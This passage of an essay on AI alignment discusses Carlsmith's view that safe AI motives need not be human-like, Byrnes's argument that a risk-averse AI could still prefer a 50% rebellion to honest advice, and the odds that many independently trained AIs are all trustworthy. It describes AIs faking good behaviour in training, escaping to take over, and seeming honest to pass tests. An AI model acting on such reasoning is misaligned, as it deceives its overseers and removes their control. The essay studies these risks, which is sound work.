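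The philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions whether an AI's motives have to resemble ours. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, he argues that they need only produce safe behaviour in every situation the AI actually meets where it could go rogue. An AI that refused to deceive people for reasons no human would recognise would be good enough. If he is right, copying human drives is one of many ways to get a safe AI, and perhaps not the easiest. Carlsmith admits that his standard leaves some familiar dangers. An AI with long-term aims might look for a harmful plan that its scruples do not forbid, and it might behave well during training just to protect its real aims.

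Another alternative would make the exact target matter even less. A reader of Byrnes's notes recommended a report by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley on making AIs averse to risk. With almost any goal, such an AI would prefer a modest, guaranteed payment to a gamble on taking over the world. Byrnes replied with a case in which the AI's advice is the only defence against a rogue rival. If rebelling has a 50% chance of success and honest advice has a smaller chance of persuading people and so saving everyone, the AI does better by rebelling, because failure is equally bad for it either way and a successful rebellion is worth more to it than successful advice. The reader granted that this was a flaw but thought that people who trusted the AI completely would follow its advice nearly every time. Byrnes answered that an AI trusted that much could take what it wanted without any risk.

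An essay in Asterisk is more hopeful about learning from the brain. It agrees with Byrnes that some of the best ideas for AI alignment will come from studying how the brain's steering part trains the rest, but it doesn't endorse any particular set of drives.

How much variation a designer could accept depends on what varies. Whether the AI took pride in chess or birdsong would hardly matter, but whether it counted strangers as people and told the truth when nobody could check would matter a great deal. A somewhat distorted idea of a good future would be acceptable in an AI that only gave advice, because people would still make the decisions, but not in one that acted alone. Even the adviser would need to care about the future the right amount. If it cared too little, it would overlook what was important, and if it cared too much, it would escape and take over the job itself. Byrnes thinks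 some people care the right amount, so an AI might too.

The number of independently trained AIs matters as well. Suppose a design produces a trustworthy character 99 times out of 100. That would be an excellent success rate for raising children, and a town can cope with one untrustworthy person in 100 because the other 99 restrain him. But if 70 groups each use the design to train their own AI, and any untrustworthy one could seize control, the chance that all 70 are trustworthy is 0.99⁷⁰, or about 49%.

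Unlike parents, designers can copy a finished mind. They could train many AIs, choose the best and run only exact copies of it, so the method would not have to work every time. But they would have to be able to tell which AIs were trustworthy. An AI that had learned only to seem honest might pass the same tests as an honest one, and Byrnes says his plan still lacks a way to test each of its assumptions.
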